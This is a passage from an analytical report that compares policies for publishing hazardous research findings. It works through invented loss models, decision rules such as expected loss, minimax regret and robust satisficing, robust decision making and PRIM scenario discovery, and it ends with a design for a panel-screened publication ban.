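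Careers also affect compliance. Szilard noticed in 1939 that withholding a paper is a bigger sacrifice for a young physicist than for a famous one, and he suggested paying the young ones extra. A dated record of who made a discovery, like the one Breit promised, is cheaper and deals with the fear of losing credit, but it does less for someone who needs a published paper to get a job this year.

### When a short delay is worth having

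Critics of restriction say that it is futile because the finding will come out anyway. For long delays they are usually right. But a restriction only has to last until the defence is in place, and the rediscovery formula shows how long that can be. Withholding is worthwhile when e × H is greater than B, the benefit lost. If we put exp(−nrT) in place of e and solve for the time that defenders need, the condition becomes:

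T < ln(H/B) / (nr)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The colleague in the earlier example expected publication to cause 100 units of harm and withholding to lose 10 units of benefit. With four rival groups that each find the result once every two years, withholding is worthwhile if the fix will take less than about 14 months. If the harm is actually ten times larger, that limit rises only to about 28 months. Halving the number of rivals instead would raise it just as much. So when the fix is years away, finding out who else is close to the result may matter more than arguing about the size of the harm.

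This condition doesn't account for leaks. If ten holders each have a 5 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that all of them stay silent is 60 per cent. Multiplying this by the 61 per cent chance of avoiding rediscovery for three months gives an effectiveness of about 36 per cent, if the two risks are independent. The restriction would still prevent 36 of the 100 units of harm and lose 10 units of benefit. The condition also treats B as fixed, although a three-month delay usually sacrifices much less benefit than permanent secrecy, so it understates the case for short delays.

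AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed systems before attackers have similar ones without safeguards. The same reasoning supports delaying publication of a software flaw by a few weeks, but not staying silent for years about a weakness in encryption, since others will probably find it in that time. It is better to immediately tell the people who must replace the encryption method, warn the public that it is unsafe, and withhold only the details of the attack for as long as they stay secret.

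Anyone who asks for a delay should be able to name the fix, the people building it and the date when most users will have it. If they can't, they have no value of T to put into the formula, and the delay will hurt readers without helping defenders finish a fix.

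## Choosing a rule for comparing the policies

When estimates of harm, benefit and effectiveness span wide ranges, each of the three policies is the best one for some values in those ranges. Choosing a policy therefore also requires a rule for comparing one that usually does well with one that seldom does very badly. Decision theorists offer several such rules, and they lead to different choices even in a very simple model of publication.

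### A loss model with four futures

Suppose a policy will cover one class of hazardous findings. H is still the harm from open publication, and e is still a restriction's effectiveness. B now means the whole benefit of open publication, because each restriction loses a different share of it. Strong norms lose 20 per cent, since vetted readers can still see the details, and a ban loses 80 per cent.

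A policy's loss is the harm that still happens plus the benefit that nobody gets:

- no norms: H
- strong norms: (1 − e)H + 0.2B
- ban: (1 − e)H + 0.8B

The numbers are invented for illustration. B is 100 units, and H is either 10 or 500. Restrictions either hold or leak, and they leak if someone breaks them or someone else makes the same discovery. If they hold, norms prevent 50 per cent of the harm and a ban prevents 90 per cent. If they leak, norms prevent 10 per cent and a ban 20 per cent.

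If the harm is high and restrictions hold, norms let through 250 of the 500 units of harm and lose 20 units of benefit, for a total loss of 270. The ban lets through 50 units of harm and loses 80 units of benefit, for a total loss of 130.

| Future | No norms | Strong norms | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low harm, restrictions hold | 10 | 25 | 81 |
| Low harm, restrictions leak | 10 | 29 | 88 |
| High harm, restrictions hold | 500 | 270 | 130 |
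| High harm, restrictions leak | 500 | 470 | 480 |

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) reports that decision theorists agree on rejecting a policy if another does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. All three policies here pass that test, so the harder task is choosing among them. Manski adds that no rule can show one of the three to be optimal, and that a rule can only make the choice reasonable.

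### Expected loss

The most familiar rule is to weight each loss by its probability and choose the policy with the lowest total. Let q be the probability that the harm is high, and suppose that restrictions are as likely to hold as to leak. Norms then lose 27 units on average if the harm is low (halfway between 25 and 29) and 370 if it is high. Doing the same for the other policies gives these expected losses:

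- no norms: 10 + 490q
- strong norms: 27 + 343q
- ban: 84.5 + 220.5q

No norms and strong norms have the same expected loss when 147q = 17, so q is about 12 per cent. Strong norms and a ban have the same expected loss when 122.5q = 57.5, so q is about 47 per cent. Expected loss is therefore lowest with no norms when q is below about 12 per cent, with strong norms when q is between the two thresholds, and with a ban when q is above about 47 per cent.

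Officials can use these boundaries without knowing q exactly. One who puts it at 15 per cent and another who puts it at 45 per cent should still vote for the same policy. But the boundaries depend on the probability of a leak. If restrictions were certain to hold, norms would become worthwhile when q reached 6 per cent, and a ban when it reached 29 per cent. If restrictions were certain to leak, norms would become worthwhile only when q reached 39 per cent, and a ban would not be justified even if the harm were certain to be high.

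In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas applies the same rule to research that could have both good and bad uses. He imagines scientists deciding whether to study how a flu virus could spread through the air between people. The project has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. On average it saves 2,500 lives and causes 5,000 deaths, so the scientists should not start.

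Douglas notes that the method gives good and bad outcomes equal weight, and that governments and companies already use it for decisions about power stations and mines. His example also shows the method's weakness, because the answer reverses if the probability of an attack is below 2.5 per cent, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish 2 per cent from 5.

### The worst case

A cautious decision-maker could ignore probabilities and choose the policy whose largest loss is smallest. The largest losses are 500 for no norms, 470 for strong norms and 480 for a ban, so they would choose strong norms. Judge Warren reasoned in a similar way when he blocked the hydrogen bomb article.

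In this case the rule gives a poor reason for a sensible choice. Norms win by 10 units in a future where every policy fails, and the 140 units that a ban would save if restrictions held do not affect the result. The result also depends on knowing how much harm a leaking ban would prevent to within three percentage points, which nobody can estimate. If the figure were 23 per cent instead of 20, the ban's largest loss would be 385 + 80 = 465, and the ban would win.

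### Regret

Another rule compares the policies by their regret in each future, which is the difference between a policy's loss and the lowest loss that any of the policies achieves in that future. For example, if the harm is high and restrictions hold, the ban has the lowest loss, at 130. Strong norms have a loss of 270, so their regret is 140.

| Future | Lowest loss | Regret of no norms | Regret of strong norms | Regret of ban |
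|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low harm, restrictions hold | 10 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| Low harm, restrictions leak | 10 | 0 | 19 | 78 |
| High harm, restrictions hold | 130 | 370 | 140 | 0 |
| High harm, restrictions leak | 470 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Largest regret | | 370 | 140 | 78 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the ban. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of statistical methods for choosing policies, interprets the largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. On this interpretation, a legislature that passed the ban would owe at most 78 units if that turned out to be the wrong choice, whereas it could owe 370 if it left everything to authors.

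The regret rule favours the ban only if a ban that holds would prevent more than about 78 per cent of the harm. Suppose it prevents only 60 per cent. The ban's loss when the harm is high then rises to 200 + 80 = 280, which is 10 more than the loss under norms. The largest regret for norms drops from 140 to 19, while the ban's stays at 78, so the rule favours norms. Anyone who uses regret to argue for a ban should therefore be able to explain why a ban that holds would prevent nearly four-fifths of the harm.

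Manski notes that minimising regret can favour splitting the cases between two options when that is possible. If the law covered 61 per cent of similar findings and norms covered the rest, the largest regret would be about 55 instead of 78. Such a law would be hard to defend to two authors with equally dangerous papers if one faced prison and the other only a letter from a journal. However, *Identification Design* (2025) proves that, in a broad class of problems about comparing treatments, people who control the evidence can steer a regret minimiser who must choose a single option, but not one who can split. Laboratories control much of the evidence about their own findings, so a regulator who minimises regret should ask for the underlying data as well as the laboratory's summary.

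### Minimax regret in a study of AI policy

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) applies minimax regret to a regulator's decision about how an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. The division has to last while AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Limits on lost customer services and on delay narrow the choice.

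The regulator does not know how safety research works, so Gan lists 13 possibilities. They differ, for example, in how productive the research is and whether it also makes models more capable. For each possibility, Gan calculates the regret of each division of computing power, meaning how much higher the probability of catastrophe would be than under the best division for that possibility. The regulator then picks the division whose largest regret is smallest. In one main case, this division gives 50 per cent to capability research, 14.5 per cent to safety and the rest to customers, and its largest regret is 5.9 percentage points.

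Nearly all of that regret comes from not knowing whether safety research also speeds up capabilities. Finding out would reduce the regulator's largest regret to zero, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it at all. In the publication model, a legislature that knew whether the harm was high could choose a ban or no norms accordingly, and its largest regret would fall from 78 to 10. Knowing whether restrictions would hold would reduce it only to 71. With these numbers, money is better spent on studying the harm than on studying whether restrictions would hold.

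Gan's results also show that a division with low regret can still be very dangerous. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the chosen division leaves a 99.25 per cent probability of catastrophe. Its regret in that case is zero, because no other division that Gan tested does better, so a regulator who saw only the regrets would not see this danger. Gan's probabilities come from a scenario built on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not estimates of the real risk.

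### Doing well enough in most futures

Satisficing means preferring the policy that does acceptably well in the most futures, so it requires a limit on acceptable losses. With a limit of 200, the ban passes in three futures and each of the other policies passes in two. With a limit of 300, norms also pass in three. The ban never passes with a limit of 50, and norms pass in all four futures with a limit of 475. An analyst who sets the limit after seeing the table can get almost any answer, so analysts should set it beforehand and base it on something outside the model, such as how much damage a health service could absorb.

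The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine this rule, under the name "robust satisficing", in *Tough enough?* (2022). They say the intuition behind it is that a policy can be ideal under someone's best-guess probabilities but disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well. Rules based only on the extremes are also flawed, because they leave out everything in between.

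Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by comparing it to an election. They treat each set of probabilities that the evidence allows as a voter, and the analogy also works with futures. If each of the four futures votes for its best policy, the no-norms policy gets two votes and the others get one each. It wins only because the two restrictive policies split the vote of the high-harm futures. If either withdrew, the other would tie with the no-norms policy at two votes each. Under approval voting, where each voter supports every acceptable candidate, such splits affect the result much less. With a limit of 300, norms and the ban get three votes each, and the no-norms policy gets two.

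This defence works only if the limit is a fixed amount of loss. Analysts who practise robust decision making usually define an acceptable result by its regret, which depends on the other policies being compared. Suppose a fourth policy is to publish everything and spend 110 units on defences that prevent 60 per cent of the harm. It loses 114 units if the harm is low and 310 if it is high, whether or not secrets leak. When the harm is high and secrets leak, this policy is the best available, so the regret of the others rises. The largest regret becomes 160 for norms, 170 for the ban, 180 for the new policy and 370 for no norms. Adding the fourth policy therefore makes the minimax regret rule switch from the ban to norms, even though the rule does not choose the fourth policy.

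Elections have the same spoiler problem when a candidate with no chance of winning changes who wins. Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish later. Mogensen and Thorstad think the spoiler problem matters much more, since anyone can divide one policy into several variants. They add that whether an outcome is a catastrophe does not depend only on how much worse it is than the alternatives. For example, a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. I think this is persuasive for findings that could lead to mass deaths, and Gan's 99 per cent with zero regret is a good example of why.

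The most serious objection is that counting futures implicitly brings probabilities back in, because it gives every future the same weight, much as equal probabilities would. Suppose a policy passes in a future if its regret there is no more than 20. Norms pass in three of the original four futures, and the ban in two. An analyst then splits the future with high harm and working restrictions into three, according to whether the attack uses a virus, a chemical or a computer. The ban now passes in four of the six futures and norms still pass in three, although nothing about the world has changed.

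Mogensen and Thorstad have a partial answer to this objection. If the analyst counts sets of probabilities, and none of them is uniquely correct, the count is not itself a probability. They concede that the objection is harder to answer when the analyst counts futures, because exactly one future will come true. They also accept that some other voting method may be better than approval voting.

### Which futures belong on the list

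Worst-case and regret rules count a far-fetched future as much as a likely one, so an advocate could get the policy they want by arguing about a single row of the table. If the high level of harm were 700 instead of 500, the largest loss would be 650 under norms and 640 under a ban, and the worst-case rule would switch to the ban. If the future with high harm and effective restrictions were removed, the largest regret would be 19 for norms and 78 for the ban, and the regret rule would switch to norms.

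A companion study shows how much can depend on what an analyst is willing to rule out. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can guarantee both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on how long AI development is delayed. In the study's scenario, no policy can meet both limits unless safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the central estimate. If the regulator cannot rule out a lower figure, however unlikely, it cannot guarantee both.

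Expected loss handles remote possibilities better, because a future with a tiny probability has little influence unless its harm is enormous. But it also requires a list of possible futures. Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that decision theory deals with "known unknowns", and the decision-maker has to specify the possible states of the world in advance. None of the rules protects against a kind of misuse that nobody thought of. Testing policies across many more futures makes the result less dependent on any one of them, although someone still has to decide what range to test.

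### Should one form probabilities anyway?

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think it is a mistake to avoid using probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, who concedes that the evidence on climate change does not determine every probability. His advice is still to use expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

The publication model partly supports him. If restrictions have a 50 per cent chance of holding, a ban has the lowest expected loss only when the probability of high harm is above 47 per cent. A legislature that passes the ban to minimise regret is acting as if it believed the probability was that high, and its critics can fairly ask whether it does.

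Dominitz and Manski reply that there is often little credible basis for choosing the probabilities. They write about missing data in surveys, where analysts must guess how people who did not respond would have answered. An analyst who turns such a guess into a precise distribution gets a conclusion that is precise but not credible. The problem is at least as bad for hazardous findings, which have no equivalent of the tax records that a survey researcher can sometimes check.

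Giving every future the same probability does not solve this. In the original table, q would be 50 per cent and the ban would win by less than 4 units. If the analyst had listed two levels of low harm, both close to 10, q would fall to a third and norms would win by about 17 units.

Research on climate policy shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, compared policies across 100 combinations of climate and economic models. The policy that minimised the largest regret across those combinations eliminated net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximised expected welfare, with the models given equal probabilities, took nearly thirty years longer. The rule may not explain the whole gap, because the policy with the lowest average regret also reached net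 zero in 2050. With equal weights and the same options, minimising average regret should select the same policy as maximising average welfare. The researchers calculated the expected-welfare policy separately from the other candidates, which may account for some of the difference.

A compromise is to use probabilities where people can agree on them and regret where they cannot. Suppose everyone accepts even odds that restrictions hold, but one official puts the probability of high harm at 5 per cent and another at 60 per cent. The first prefers no norms and the second a ban. Norms are about 10 units worse than no norms by the first official's figures, and 16 units worse than a ban by the second's. A ban is 61 units worse than no norms by the first official's figures, and having no norms is 87 units worse than a ban by the second's.

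Norms remain the best compromise even if q could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. Their largest expected regret is then 65, against 74.5 for the ban and 195 for no norms. The ban came first in the earlier comparison because the regret rule gave full weight to the future in which it works, but that advantage shrinks once there is an even chance that it leaks. Supporters of a ban therefore need good evidence that it would hold, as well as evidence that the findings are dangerous.

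### The precautionary principle

People often appeal to precaution to settle arguments about dangerous research. Dual use is the idea that the same research can serve good and bad ends, and Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) counts the idea's connection with the precautionary principle as a strength. However, versions of the principle differ a great deal.

A weak version of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a danger is no excuse for failing to take cost-effective precautions. Hardly anyone would object, but someone still has to estimate H, B and e to work out which precautions are cost-effective. Clarke (2009), in *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle*, concludes that weak versions may be suitable for regulating new technologies but are not importantly different from cost-benefit analysis.

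A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an action that might cause a catastrophe until someone shows that it is safe. But withholding a finding can also be dangerous, for example when the finding is a flaw in encryption that banks and hospitals still rely on. A strict reading would therefore forbid both publishing and withholding it.

A precautionary, worst-case rule cannot decide between norms and no norms without an estimate of how much defenders need the finding. In the loss model's worst future, the loss is 450 + 0.2B with norms and 500 without them, and B rises with the defenders' need. The rule favours norms when B is 100, but open publication when B is above 250.

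In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, the philosopher Seumas Miller describes a similar disagreement about openness. One view is that scientists who share their work freely will stay ahead of those who build weapons in secret. The other is that a capable team in an authoritarian state can read everything those scientists publish, share nothing and eventually pull ahead. A cautious person will therefore want to publish if they hold the first view and to restrict publication if they hold the second.

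Miller also discusses the principle that people should not foreseeably give others the means to do great harm. Under this principle, arming an attacker is worse than failing to help a defender. That is a reasonable standard for an individual scientist, but it suits a government less well, because a government is responsible for protecting people from attacks whether or not its own scientists made them possible.

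The case for precaution is stronger when a mistake can't be reversed, such as publishing too soon. Irreversibility is a good reason to wait if waiting will bring better information, but a much weaker one during an epidemic, when people may die before the paper comes out.

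## Running a robust decision analysis

With only four futures, adding or removing a single row can change which policy comes out best. Robust decision making (RDM) instead tests policies against hundreds or thousands of futures. Analysts look for the conditions under which each policy fails, then try to design one that fails less often. Researchers at RAND developed the method from the 1990s onwards, and Lempert and colleagues set it out at length in 2003. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the goal as helping people manage uncertainty through their choice of action, without relying on science to reduce all of it.

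RDM reverses predict-then-act analysis by starting with a proposed policy and looking for the conditions under which it would fail. Two officials can agree on what those conditions are even if they disagree about how likely they are, because the search doesn't depend on either official's estimate of the odds.

### The steps

An analysis goes through five steps, usually more than once:

1. The people involved list the uncertainties they cannot control, the policies they could choose, the relationships that link policies to results, and the measures of success.
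2. A computer generates many futures, each with one value for every uncertainty.
3. The computer scores every policy in every future.
4. Analysts search the scores for the conditions that the failures have in common.
5. The people involved change the policies to deal with those conditions, and the analysts test the new versions.

The uncertainties for a publication policy include H, B and e. The loss model supplies the relationships, and the measure of success can be loss or regret.

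A water agency in Southern California went through these steps in 2007, as *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes. The agency's 2005 plan had ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure if costs were at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. The plan failed in 120. Three of the six uncertainties explained the failures, but only in combination: less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and larger than expected effects of climate change on imported water.

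The agency could then address that combination. Checking the same plan every five years, and correcting it if supply fell too far behind demand, reduced the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and more water storage for dry years reduced them to 25. Most of the improvement came from being ready to change the plan, which cost little at the start.

RAND's work on terrorism insurance shows how a single fixed assumption can reverse a result. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from nothing to full compensation, along with 16 other uncertainties. In RAND's analysis, the guarantee saved taxpayers money at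 almost any level of payment except the one the two agencies had assumed.

An analysis of publication policy could go wrong in the same way if it assumes that secrets never leak. But both success stories come from RAND, and neither shows that the decisions worked out better in practice.

Analysts can also use a computer to look for counterexamples to their own conclusions. An early RDM study of climate policy compared carbon taxes with a combination of taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures. The combination did better unless climate damage was small or new technology spread easily. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for plausible futures that would contradict this finding, and it found none.

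### Finding the conditions for failure

When a model has 17 or 30 uncertainties, nobody can see the pattern in a policy's failures by reading a table. Scenario discovery is a search for a short description of the futures in which the policy fails, such as "rainfall drops by a tenth and imports are scarce". Analysts usually do it with an algorithm called PRIM (the Patient Rule Induction Method), which *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) sets out formally.

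PRIM starts with a box that contains every future, each labelled 1 if the policy fails and 0 if it doesn't. For each uncertainty, it tries cutting a thin slice of futures off the top or the bottom of the range. It keeps whichever cut leaves the highest share of failures in the box, and repeats this until few futures remain. This produces a series of smaller and smaller boxes. The analyst can then widen a box wherever this doesn't lower the share of failures, or remove its futures and search the rest for another cluster of failures.

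A box's density is the share of its futures that are failures, and its coverage is the share of all failures that it contains. Cutting the box down usually raises density and lowers coverage, so a person has to choose where to stop. In EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, 89 of 882 futures are of interest. The first box has a density of 100 per cent but a coverage of only 51 per cent. It also restricts six uncertainties at once, which would be hard to explain to a legislature. A rougher box that restricts only one or two may be more useful.

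PRIM can go wrong if there are too few futures. Suppose the true share of failures in a slice is μ, and the slice contains n randomly drawn futures. The observed share then has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n. If μ is one half, the typical error is 22 percentage points with five futures and 2 points with 500. A large error can make the algorithm cut the wrong slice, and Arzamasov found that boxes based on small samples are largely random.

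A partial remedy is to train a second, faster model on the results so far and use it to label many more futures. In Arzamasov's tests, this reduced the number of simulations needed by 75 per cent on average. This step is unnecessary for a simple model of publication policy, since a laptop can score a million futures in seconds. The analyst can't work out how wide the ranges should be by running more simulations, however.

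### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares robust strategies with optimal and precautionary ones. In its example, the people of an imaginary village want economic development, which would pollute their clear lake. If pollution rises above some unknown level, the lake will suddenly turn murky, perhaps permanently.

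ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a course exercise that partly rebuilds the study, describes the lake model. Each year the lake retains a fifth of its phosphorus, a pollutant that feeds algae, and gains about 0.1 units from nature and L units from the village. Once phosphorus passes the threshold, another 0.25 units a year recycle within the lake. If L stays constant, phosphorus settles at (0.1 + L)/0.8 in a clear lake and (0.35 + L)/0.8 in a murky one.

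If the threshold is 0.3, the clear lake can take at most 0.14 units of pollution a year. If the village goes over that and the lake turns murky, stopping all pollution leaves the phosphorus at about 0.44, still above the threshold, so the lake stays murky. With a threshold of 0.9, the lake would recover once the pollution stopped. Because the village doesn't know the threshold, it doesn't know how much pollution is safe or whether a mistake would be permanent.

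The threshold is probably near 0.8, on the best evidence. The optimal strategy under that evidence, meaning the one with the highest expected value, starts at 0.31 units a year, more than twice what a lake with a threshold of 0.3 can tolerate. The course compared it with a cautious strategy that starts at 0.01 and keeps a wider safety margin. The optimal strategy does better by about 8 units of value if the threshold is really 0.9, but the cautious strategy does better by about 293 if it is 0.3.

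If these were the only two possibilities, the village should choose the optimal strategy only if it thought the odds of a high threshold were better than about 37 to 1 (293/8). The exercise did not fully reproduce the original study, and its designer guessed the cautious strategy's settings from a graph, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But the village would still need to be very confident in its evidence to choose the optimal strategy.

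Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of a robust strategy: one that gives up some optimal performance to depend less on assumptions, one that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, and one that keeps options open. All three led to similar strategies. They concluded that this kind of analysis captures the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its shortcomings. In *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) studied the lake again and found that the strategy with the highest expected utility did much worse under deep uncertainty.

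It is surprising that the three definitions agreed, because the rules for comparing publication policies often disagreed. One likely reason is that the village could finely adjust its starting level, rate of increase and safety margin, whereas the publication model had only three very different policies. Lempert and Collins found that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options. Their finding is a good reason to look for policies between norms and a ban.

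The lake is an easier problem than publishing in one respect, because the village learns about the threshold as it gets closer and can cut its pollution in time.

### Has anyone done this for AI?

*Rebooting AI Governance* (Reddel, 2023) proposed applying these methods to AI governance, using a simulation in which developers, regulators and the public respond to one another. Reddel knew of no earlier attempt. A 2026 project proposal on an online forum made a similar case, and its author hadn't seen an earlier attempt either. The closest existing work is Gan's minimax regret study of computing power. Nobody appears to have published a robust decision analysis of publication policy, so the example here uses invented numbers.

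### Publication policy in 15 futures

In the loss model, only the ratio of harm to benefit (H/B) affects which policy is best, so we can measure every loss in units of B. We consider ratios of 0.1, 0.5, 2, 5 and 20. If restrictions hold, norms prevent 50 per cent of the harm and a ban prevents 90 per cent. If they partly hold, norms prevent 30 per cent and a ban 50 per cent. If they leak, norms prevent 10 per cent and a ban 20 per cent. Combining the five ratios with the three levels of effectiveness gives 15 futures.

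The table gives the regret in every future. For example, when H/B is 5 and restrictions hold, the regrets of 370 and 140 units from the four-future model become 3.7 and 1.4.

| Restrictions | H/B | No norms | Strong norms | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Hold | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Hold | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Hold | 5 | 3.70 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Hold | 20 | 17.20 | 7.40 | 0 |
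| Partly hold | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Partly hold | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Partly hold | 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Partly hold | 5 | 1.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Partly hold | 20 | 9.20 | 3.40 | 0 |
| Leak | 0.1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Leak | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Leak | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Leak | 5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Leak | 20 | 3.20 | 1.40 | 0 |

If the acceptable limit on regret is 0.5B, half the benefit of open publication, strong norms stay within this limit in 11 futures, the ban in 10 and no norms in 9. A lead of one future is a weak reason to prefer strong norms, and it disappears if the limit rises to 0.55B.

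The pattern of failures is more informative than the count. Norms fail only when H/B is 5 or more, and the ban fails only when it is 0.5 or less. PRIM would find the norms' failures by removing futures in steps. It would start with all 15 futures, of which 4 are failures, a density of 27 per cent. Removing the futures with the lowest H/B raises the density to 33 per cent, more than any other single cut. Removing the next two levels of H/B raises it to 44 and then 67 per cent, leaving a box with all four failures and two successes. One more cut, leaving only an H/B of 20, raises the density to 100 per cent but excludes one of the failures. Cutting by effectiveness isn't worthwhile at any stage.

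The ban fails under slightly different conditions. A box with H/B of 0.5 or less contains all five of its failures and one success. Adding the condition that restrictions partly hold or leak leaves four failures and no successes. The ban does worst when the findings are fairly harmless and people evade it.

The ban is still the minimax regret choice, with a maximum regret of 0.78B, compared with 7.4B for norms and 17.2B for no norms. This result is partly built into the model. The ban loses 0.8B of benefit and is always at least as effective as norms at preventing harm, so its regret can never exceed 0.8B, while the regret of norms grows without limit as the harm increases. Extending the range of H/B far enough upwards will always make the ban the minimax regret choice. Supporters of a ban should therefore defend the assumption that it never does worse than norms at preventing harm, because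 the result depends on it.

### Where one policy overtakes another

Because the model is so simple, a little algebra gives the exact boundaries that PRIM can only approximate. Write e(norms) and e(ban) for the effectiveness of each restriction. Norms beat no norms when

(1 − e(norms))H + 0.2B < H

which simplifies to H/B > 0.2/e(norms). A ban beats norms when

(1 − e(ban))H + 0.8B < (1 − e(norms))H + 0.2B

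which simplifies to H/B > 0.6/(e(ban) − e(norms)).

| Restrictions | Norms beat no norms when H/B is above | A ban beats norms when H/B is above |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Partly hold | 0.67 | 3 |
| Leak | 2 | 6 |

The less effective the restrictions are, the more dangerous a finding must be to justify either of them. Norms are best between the two boundaries, but only if they are more than a quarter as effective as a ban, because they lose a quarter as much benefit. If norms prevented 10 per cent of the harm and a ban 50 per cent, the best policy would switch straight from no norms to a ban at an H/B of 1.6. Norms are therefore a poor compromise if researchers would ignore them but obey the law.

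The boundaries also show which disagreements are worth settling. In the example at the start of the report, one reviewer put the probability of misuse at 0.2 per cent and a colleague put it at 10 per cent. Misuse would do 1,000 units of damage, and withholding the paper would lose 10 units of benefit. If we treat those 10 units as the whole of B, the reviewer's H/B is 0.2 and the colleague's is 10. At all three levels of effectiveness, the reviewer should prefer no norms and the colleague should prefer a ban. Arguing about leaks wouldn't change either choice, so they should study the danger of the finding instead. Two people who estimated H/B at 2 and 5 would have much more reason to ask whether restrictions would hold.

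The boundaries can also let legislators judge whether a probability is above or below a threshold, which may be easier than estimating the probability itself. Suppose restrictions hold and H/B is either 0.1 or 20. Norms do 7.4B worse than a ban if H/B is 20, and a ban does 0.56B worse than norms if H/B is 0.1. The ban therefore has the lower expected loss if the probability that H/B is 20 is above 7 per cent. If restrictions leak, the threshold is about 30 per cent.

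### Designing a screened ban

Norms fail when findings are very harmful compared with their benefit, and the ban fails when they are fairly harmless. A policy that treated these two kinds of finding differently might avoid both problems. Suppose an expert panel reviews each finding in the area the law covers, bans publication of those it judges high-harm, and allows open publication of the rest. The panel misjudges each finding with probability m, whether or not the finding is high-harm.

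We test this screened ban on the four futures of the original loss model, where B is 100 and H is 10 or 500. When the harm is high and restrictions hold, the panel correctly bans a share 1 − m of the findings, at a loss of 130 each, and wrongly releases a share m, at a loss of 500 each. The average loss is 130 + 370m. A ban on everything loses 130, so the regret is 370m. We calculate the regret for the other futures in the same way.

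| Future | Regret of the screened ban |
|---|---|
| Low harm, restrictions hold | 71m |
| Low harm, restrictions leak | 78m |
| High harm, restrictions hold | 370m |
| High harm, restrictions leak | 10 + 20m |

The largest regret of a full ban was 78. The screened ban's largest regret is 370m, where m is the panel's error rate, so it does better than the full ban if the panel is wrong less than about 21 per cent of the time. If the panel is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the largest regret is 37, less than half that of the full ban. Because the screened ban is a mixture of the other policies, it doesn't have the lowest loss in any future, so adding it doesn't change their regrets.

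The panel's main weakness is that it may release a dangerous finding by mistake. The next round of the analysis should address this, for example by applying strong norms to whatever the panel doesn't ban. A missed finding then still gets some protection, and when the harm is high and restrictions hold, the regret falls from 370m to 140m. The drawback is that harmless findings also go through review. With a 10 per cent error rate, the largest regret falls to about 25. If the panel is wrong less than about 6 per cent of the time, using the panel without the norms is slightly better, because so few findings need the extra protection.

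An analyst can test the same two designs in each of the 15 futures, assuming a 10 per cent error rate and defining high harm as an H/B of 2 or more.

| Policy | Futures with acceptable regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| No norms | 9 | 17.2B |
| Strong norms | 11 | 7.4B |
| Ban | 10 | 0.78B |
| Screened ban, other findings published openly | 13 | 1.72B |
| Screened ban, other findings under strong norms | 14 | 0.74B |

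The version with norms passes in the most futures and has the lowest maximum regret, so two rules that gave different answers for the original policies now give the same one. As in the lake example, improving the options mattered more than choosing between the rules.

The tolerable error rate depends heavily on the worst harm in the model. In the four futures, H/B never exceeds 5, and the simpler screen could be wrong up to 21 per cent of the time and still beat a full ban. With an H/B of 20, the limit drops to 4.5 per cent, or to about 10.5 per cent if norms cover the other findings. For findings that could lead to mass deaths, a panel might have to be more reliable than any group of experts can prove it is.

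The error rate is also an average over many findings, so a low rate doesn't rule out a single catastrophic mistake. Mistakes are probably not spread evenly across findings. A panel might easily have missed the link between the Berkeley physicists' 1940 paper and plutonium, as the physicists themselves did. If the most dangerous findings are also the hardest to recognise, the true regret is higher than these figures.

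A panel has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Each member might leak the secrets they read. Reviews take time, which could delay a warning that defenders need this week. A law that bans whatever a panel judges to be dangerous is also less definite than one that names a class of virus data, so it would be harder to defend in an American court. The screened ban is worth considering mainly where the law can first define a narrow subject and the panel then makes exceptions within it.

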